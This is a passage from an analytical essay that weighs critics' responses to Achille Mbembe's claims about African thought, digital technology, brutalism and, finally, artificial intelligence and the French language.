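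Bahi also thinks Mbembe misread two African writers he did discuss, Hountondji and the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o. In Newell and Pype's summary of the dispute, Mbembe used both as examples of people who want to decolonize knowledge by removing whatever is not African. Bahi replies that Hountondji wanted to "critically reappropriate" local knowledge and make it part of living research. He reads Ngũgĩ's case for writing in African languages as an argument that languages affect how people think, and that scholars who work in more languages could therefore explore more ideas. This view is close to the "pluriversalism" that Mbembe recommends, in which different traditions of knowledge meet as equals.

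If Bahi is right, Mbembe treated two possible allies as opponents. The mistake about Hountondji is the more serious one, because Hountondji spent much of his career on how to use African traditions without assuming that all Africans think alike, and Mbembe's argument faces the same problem.

### Are these ideas specially African?

Even if many Africans did see persons and objects as joined, so did many other people. Geschiere mentions Melanesian cargo cults, whose followers expect their ancestors to send them Western goods, the return of shamans in Mongolia, and the "native perspective" that Eduardo Viveiros de Castro describes in Amazonia. He finds similar ideas in the West, in New Age movements and among farmers in Normandy, who in the 1970s still hired specialists to send witchcraft back to the attacker. Mbembe partly concedes this. He tells Confavreux that he draws on Amerindian as well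 as African metaphysics because both divide the world less sharply into subjects and objects, and that they help him form "hypotheses", which is a more modest claim than the one in the lecture.

Africa might still be special because of its history. Mbembe ended the lecture by calling the continent the last territory on Earth not yet "entirely subjected to the rule of capital". Geschiere prefers this historical argument to the cultural one because it relates African ideas to the continent's place in the world and allows comparison with other places on the edge of capitalism.

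The argument could be true even if, as Mbembe holds, Africa suffered capitalist brutality before anyone else. Traders and companies took people and minerals out of Africa for centuries without making most farmers there depend on a wage. But the argument lacks evidence that open forms of knowledge survive better where capital is weaker. Geschiere's own material suggests otherwise, since money spread very quickly through the forest societies where he finds such knowledge.

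### Phones and spirits

Newell and Pype nevertheless think that the comparison between digital life and older African ideas is worth pursuing. They prefer the word "extrahuman" for the webs of people, objects, animals and spirits that Mbembe has in mind. Their best example is the *nkisi*, a Kongo power object that spirits inhabited and that gave people access to an invisible world. A smartphone similarly gives access to a world that nobody can touch. It keeps dead people's pages available and offers its owner choices that algorithms have generated partly from traces left by others. The comparison also reverses the usual story that Africans are always catching up with other people's technology.

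Newell's *Decolonizing Science, Digitizing the Occult* (2021) adds fieldwork among the *brouteurs* of Côte d'Ivoire, internet scammers who build false romances on social media and show off the money they make. They are widely rumoured to use occult means to trap their online lovers. Mbembe did not invent the link between the internet and the occult, since Ivorians already make it themselves.

However, this is evidence about the present. People often explain a new device with ideas they already have, and that doesn't mean the ideas anticipated the device. Bernal also notes that many people in Europe and North America fetishize their phones and always keep them close.

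Geschiere has evidence that screens may even work against the old fluidity. In the village disputes over witchcraft that he has attended among the Maka since 1971, somebody always contested the accusation. Accusing people is also risky there, because neighbours may decide that the accuser is "like the owl who calls the witches". At a conference in Yaoundé in 2005, a friend of his showed a short film of a girl denouncing her elders for drawing her into a group of witches. The whole audience, most of them university students, took her side. He had never seen such agreement in a village, and he puts it down to the safe distance from which they were watching. (When he later showed Mbembe a copy, Mbembe told him that the whole thing was a fake.)

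One audience doesn't prove much, but Geschiere sees the same tendency in Ghanaian and Nigerian video films, whose special effects leave no doubt about who the witch is. If he is right, media can give a fixed form to ideas that people used to argue about, and the affinity between digital and African "plasticity" is weaker than Mbembe supposes.

### Preparation and guidance

"Anticipated" could also mean that African traditions prepared people for digital technology, which would help to explain why they adopted it so quickly. Bernal offers a simpler explanation. She found that Eritreans abroad were early internet users because they already had busy social and political networks across borders. She suggests that online life has since brought people in the global North closer to an African way of living, in which keeping up one's networks is a lifelong project. This is another generalization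 about Africans, but a researcher could test it by comparing how many contacts people keep up and what they use them for. Testing Mbembe's explanation would mean comparing places with similar incomes and phone coverage but different beliefs about objects, which nobody in this debate has tried.

Mbembe himself is cautious about taking guidance from animism. He tells Confavreux that returning to it "isn't without its risks" at a time when reason is under siege, and he wants to criticize reason without going to war against it. Geschiere tries to draw a practical lesson from Maka healers, who "armour" their clients against attack with charged objects, baths and herbs. The armour works only if the client obeys certain prohibitions. Geschiere compares these protections with attempts to discipline Facebook and block Russian trolls, and doubts that those attempts will work any better.

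Geschiere's account of village accusations may be more useful. A Maka villager who accuses someone of witchcraft has to face neighbours who know both of them and may accuse the villager in return, while a stranger who shares an accusation online usually risks nothing. Designers of social networks could learn from that difference, which Geschiere could describe because he had spent decades with one people in eastern Cameroon.

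## Pessimism, optimism and room for action

Geschiere's comparison between Maka villages and social networks at least gives designers something to try, which Mbembe seldom does. Mbembe's critics disagree about how much hope he leaves people. Bernal, responding to the lecture, thinks he is too optimistic about technology, while some reviewers of *Brutalisme* find him too bleak. The two views are compatible because they concern different works.

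"Pessimism" can mean several things. A writer can think that existing technology does only harm and still expect a good future, for instance after a revolution, or can value that technology and still expect disaster. A writer can also be hopeful about the future without knowing how people should bring it about. Bertocci criticizes how Mbembe sees existing technology, and Tranchant criticizes him for not saying what anyone should do, but hardly anyone accuses him of thinking that the future is hopeless.

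### The hopeful lecture

Bernal calls Mbembe "surprisingly optimistic about digital transformations in Africa", especially given that he wrote "Necropolitics". He ended the lecture by describing Africa as "the only place on Earth where people can still come and begin anew". This reminds her of Wakanda, the never-colonized kingdom in the film *Black Panther* that grew powerful from a rare mineral. She objects that in the real world, African minerals still mostly enrich companies and consumers elsewhere.

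She mainly asks what happens "when necropolitics are digitized" and rulers who claim power over life and death also have algorithms and digital surveillance. Her evidence comes from the 2010s, when many African states shut down the internet during political mobilization. Ethiopia reportedly put spyware on the computers of Ethiopians living in the United States. The Eritrean government kept connections very slow, and smartphone users there could get online only by buying time in an internet café. She also mentions that many Congolese initially distrusted mobile phones because officials and security agents were the first to have them.

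Bernal herself used to be more hopeful. Until 2013 she studied how Eritreans used digital media to get around state control. Then Edward Snowden revealed the United States government's mass surveillance programmes, and she began to study how states and corporations use the same technology to increase their power.

Most of Bernal's examples are about controlling information, which she calls "infopolitics", a term partly inspired by Mbembe's. A slow internet connection is not a decision about who may die, but the two kinds of power come closer together in war. When fighting began in Tigray in November 2020, Ethiopia's government cut off telephone and internet service, and most of the region stayed offline for about two years. People could not easily call for help, and outsiders learned of massacres late. The shutdown came after Bernal wrote her essay, and it supports her question better than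 the examples she had then.

The Ethiopian spyware also shows how hard it can be to fight back. An American citizen in Maryland sued Ethiopia, saying that its spyware had recorded his family's internet calls. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not sue Ethiopia because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad.

Bernal sees some room for action. She points to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, and hopes that limits on collecting and keeping personal data will make the internet safer for people who come to it late. She also thinks that Africans who have lived under colonizers and despots can bring useful experience to struggles over digital rights. Mbembe offered nothing so definite in the lecture, though she acknowledges that it was only a provisional sketch. His book *Brutalisme*, though not written to answer her, makes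 it hard to call him optimistic about states with databases.

### The dark book

Bertocci writes that Mbembe at times seems not to apply one of his own ideas to technology. Bertocci finds this idea in *Brutalisme* and calls it "anticipatory presence", meaning that a better society already exists in the present in a hidden form, above all in Africa. He therefore regards Mbembe's hope for the planet as a "concrete utopia", something people can start building now. In those moments, however, existing technology appears as "alienation only, pure dominance and obscurity", and hope comes only after destruction. Bertocci worries about the effect on readers, who may be less able than Mbembe to face such a bleak view. He suggests beginning where the book ends, by writing about and building the infrastructure of a shared world.

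Martins reports that in *Brutalisme* Mbembe still admires the phone as a means of self-styling and treats it as a major aesthetic event. He also admires how easily algorithmic technology adapts to new cultures. Some of the optimism that Bernal criticized therefore survived in the book that others find so dark. In *The Earthly Community*, Mbembe also writes of the technical objects of old African societies that "if they could rouse life, they could also rouse death". This is the ambivalence Bertocci misses, but Mbembe does not ask which features of a modern phone or database rouse life and which rouse death.

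Bernal gives the example of an enormous robot she saw in Belgium's Africa Museum, designed by the Congolese engineer Thérèse Izay Kirongozi. Robots of this kind direct traffic in several Congolese cities. They are a local invention and help people cross the road, but their cameras also send pictures to the police. Whether a city should want more of them depends partly on who can see the pictures and how long the police keep them.

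Martins finds *Brutalisme* more pessimistic than the books before and after it. Mbembe ended *Politiques de l'inimitié* (2016) with an "ethics of the passer-by", which praised people who move across borders, and in *La communauté terrestre* he presents a "last utopia". But Martins insists that living beings reduced to raw material can still resist. He quotes "Grito negro" ("Black Cry"), a poem by the Mozambican José Craveirinha, whose speaker tells his boss that he is coal. The boss mines him and burns him to power machines, but the speaker says this will not last forever, because coal can burn everything around it.

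The poem is a very good reply to the image of people as fuel, but it is less helpful with digital extraction. Miners can stop a mine by refusing to work, but a company that has ten years of data on someone's purchases and movements can keep using that data after she closes her account. To stop this, she would need a right to have the data deleted, or enough other people leaving at the same time to hurt the business.

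Ekotto writes that reading *Brutalism* "occasionally feels like scrolling through some sort of academic darknet". But she also finds glimpses of other possibilities in it, such as the idea that every country has part of its population abroad, which might help people reimagine borders. Her more serious objection is that Mbembe does not engage deeply with African cultural production, although African artists have long worked on the problems he describes. She names the novelist Akwaeke Emezi, who draws on Igbo ideas to write about gender and spirituality, and Léonard Pongo, whose series "Primordial Earth" is about the environment. She also recommends the work of Fatou Kandé Senghor and the collages of Wangechi Mutu.

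Mbembe does discuss African art, and he devotes much of the end of the book to objects that Europeans took to their museums. According to the summary in Multitudes' *Tous les articles par Achille Mbembe*, his interview with Yala Kisukidi about *Brutalisme* treats art as a reserve of life and possibility and draws on Tutuola and the Congolese writer Sony Labou Tansi. Both men died in the 1990s, whereas Ekotto wants him to look at artists who are working now. She is probably right, though she does not recommend any of them for what they say about computers.

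### Repair without a programme

Tranchant likes Mbembe's idea that Africa can teach the world to repair its ties with other living things. But he criticizes him for leaving open how to translate this into politics and how anyone would set up the "democracy of the living" that Mbembe hopes for.

Mbembe makes no proposal, either for rivers or for the machines he includes in his "We", that is as specific as New Zealand's law on the Whanganui River. In 2017 the country's parliament made the river a legal person and gave it two human representatives, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori tribes of the river. Because the arrangement is specific, people can debate whether the representatives have enough power, or what should happen if they disagree.

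Tranchant finds Mbembe clearer about borders. Mbembe wants people to invent political forms and kinds of belonging that are "ever more flexible, foldable and mobile", but he adds no programme. Tranchant also wonders whether dismantling borders would itself be brutalism, since brutalism means breaking up existing forms. The comparison seems hasty, because a government that abolishes a visa does not crush anybody.

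In the interview with Kisukidi, Mbembe discussed one fairly definite proposal, an African space of free movement. The African Union adopted a protocol on this in 2018, but it needs fifteen ratifications to come into force, and only a handful of states have ratified it. The proposal's goal is clear enough, but it lacks an account of how to persuade the other governments to ratify.

Tranchant's most interesting example concerns sex and gender. In the chapter "Virilism", Mbembe describes colonies as places where men in power took sexual pleasure by force, and he connects this to patriarchy in general. He suggests that male domination may be weakening, partly because technology is blurring the distinction between men and women. Ekotto's summary of the chapter mentions both sex with artificial beings and devices that would stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly, without physical contact.

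Tranchant cannot tell whether Mbembe thinks this would free people. It might bring "greater equality of the genders", or it might let technology take hold of the most intimate part of life, in which case the revolt against patriarchy could be another product of the power it opposes. Tranchant writes that "Mbembe hesitates" and adds that it is hard to tell which actual experiences Mbembe has in mind.

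Mbembe's hesitation between pessimism and optimism isn't necessarily a fault, since the same technology can both help and harm people. Dating apps have helped gay men in Egypt to meet, and the Egyptian police have used the apps to entrap and arrest them. But a company can make arrests less likely by hiding its users' exact locations or letting them disguise the app on their phones. Mbembe's discussion is too general to lead to choices of this kind.

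### Flight, and two kinds of fatalism

Mbembe does not seem to have replied in print to any of these critics by name. The editors of *Philosophiques* consulted him before they printed Tranchant's review, but only about whether to spell out a racial slur in quotations from his book. His fullest answer to the charge of pessimism is in his interview with Confavreux, published in English in July 2020, before most of the reviews.

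He says there that many people continue to resist, and he is especially struck by those who flee. "Mass migrations and desertions are potential weapons," he tells Confavreux, and he thinks powerful people know this, which is why they build more camps and restrict movement. He also calls the worship of technology the twin of "collapsology", the French name for the study of civilization's coming collapse. He doesn't explain the resemblance, but presumably both treat the future as already settled, so people can only wait for it. He answers both by pointing to peoples who created a life in conditions that seemed unliveable. Their history guarantees nothing, he says, but it is a reminder that "everything is in our own hands".

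Mbembe does not seem to have given up on the future. One reviewer calls both *Brutalisme* and *La communauté terrestre* hopeful, especially the second. Ekotto notes that in *Brutalism* Mbembe also discusses the German philosopher Ernst Bloch, who defended a militant kind of hope against both blind optimism and complete pessimism. In *The Earthly Community*, Mbembe writes that "there may never be an electronic apocalypse", though he expects lesser disasters.

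It is harder to find anything in these answers that people could do with or about computers. Flight is the most practical suggestion, but it works badly against a database, because a person who leaves one country may still be identified by her fingerprints at the next border. Some migrants in Calais have burned or cut their fingertips so that Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, could not identify them. They were certainly resisting, but they did themselves terrible harm, and skin usually grows back with the same pattern. Changing the rules on what Eurodac stores would help far more people, but Mbembe's idea of desertion doesn't cover how to do that.

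His activities are more practical than his theory. He heads the Innovation Foundation for Democracy, a pan-African organization based in Johannesburg. In April 2026 he gave a talk in Montreal. According to CÉRIUM's *Conversation avec Achille Mbembe* (2026), he set out his view of political engagement and politics "from below".

### Artificial intelligence since 2023

Mbembe returned to computing in his Holberg Lecture in Bergen in June 2024. Much of it is gloomy. He said value extraction was moving to digital platforms, and that people increasingly treat matter, the Earth and life as things to compute. He thought humanity was about to give "information machines and technologies of calculation" most of the work reason was supposed to do, while states and other forces tried out "all kinds of killing projects" on migrants, refugees and stateless people. This is close to Bernal's question about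 digital necropolitics, though he did not mention her.

Near the end, however, Mbembe called for an ethics aimed at "turning instruments of calculation into instruments of liberation", with new ways of counting and measuring, though he gave no example. This is his clearest statement that people could put computation to better use, and it counts against Bertocci's impression that Mbembe sees only domination in existing technology.

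He could have cited, for example, the work of Charles Heller and Lorenzo Pezzani, two researchers in London who took tools normally used to watch the sea for migrants and showed who had failed to rescue them. In 2011 a boat carrying 72 people from Libya drifted in the Mediterranean for two weeks, and 63 of them died, although several ships and aircraft had come near it. Heller and Pezzani later reconstructed its course by combining survivors' testimony with satellite images and a computer model of winds and currents. Lawyers used their report in legal complaints against European states.

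Mbembe wrote about artificial intelligence more directly in *The French Language in the Era of Total Automation* (December 2026). He names Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT, and describes chatbots that correct a student's writing and suggest ideas. He thinks such systems now influence the future of dominant languages and how people everywhere acquire language skills. According to the essay's opening summary, producing text in a foreign language has never been so easy, but the multilingualism that Big Tech has shaped does not sustain "our relation to the world".

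Mbembe's position has changed modestly from his earlier work. In 2016 he wrote as if software itself drove society, and in the Holberg Lecture an unspecified "we" was handing reason over to machines. Now he says that "Big Tech" is driving the total automation of existence and that its objective is to replace social institutions with connected objects, services and apps. This partly answers Bernal's complaint that he left out the companies, though he quotes none of them to support his claim about their objective.

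The same essay's passage on the French language gives the best account of action in any of his writing on technology. He denies that a king's decree in 1539 explains how French spread around the world. Sailors, traders, teachers and missionaries carried it, and colonial conquest imposed it on Africans. But Africans "conquered" French, he argues, by working out what they could get from it and changing it as they used it. Local languages survived and took in new material, and he expects creolization, the mixing of languages into new ones, to prevail.

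One could hope that people will adapt AI as they have adapted French. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because nobody owns French, and a teacher in Dakar can change its grammar without asking permission. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can restrict changes to it, withdraw it or raise the price. A model that anyone may download and alter is more like a language, although training one still takes data and expensive computers. Since 2019, Masakhane, a network of researchers working mainly in Africa, has collected texts in African languages and built translation systems for them, often by adapting models that large companies released.
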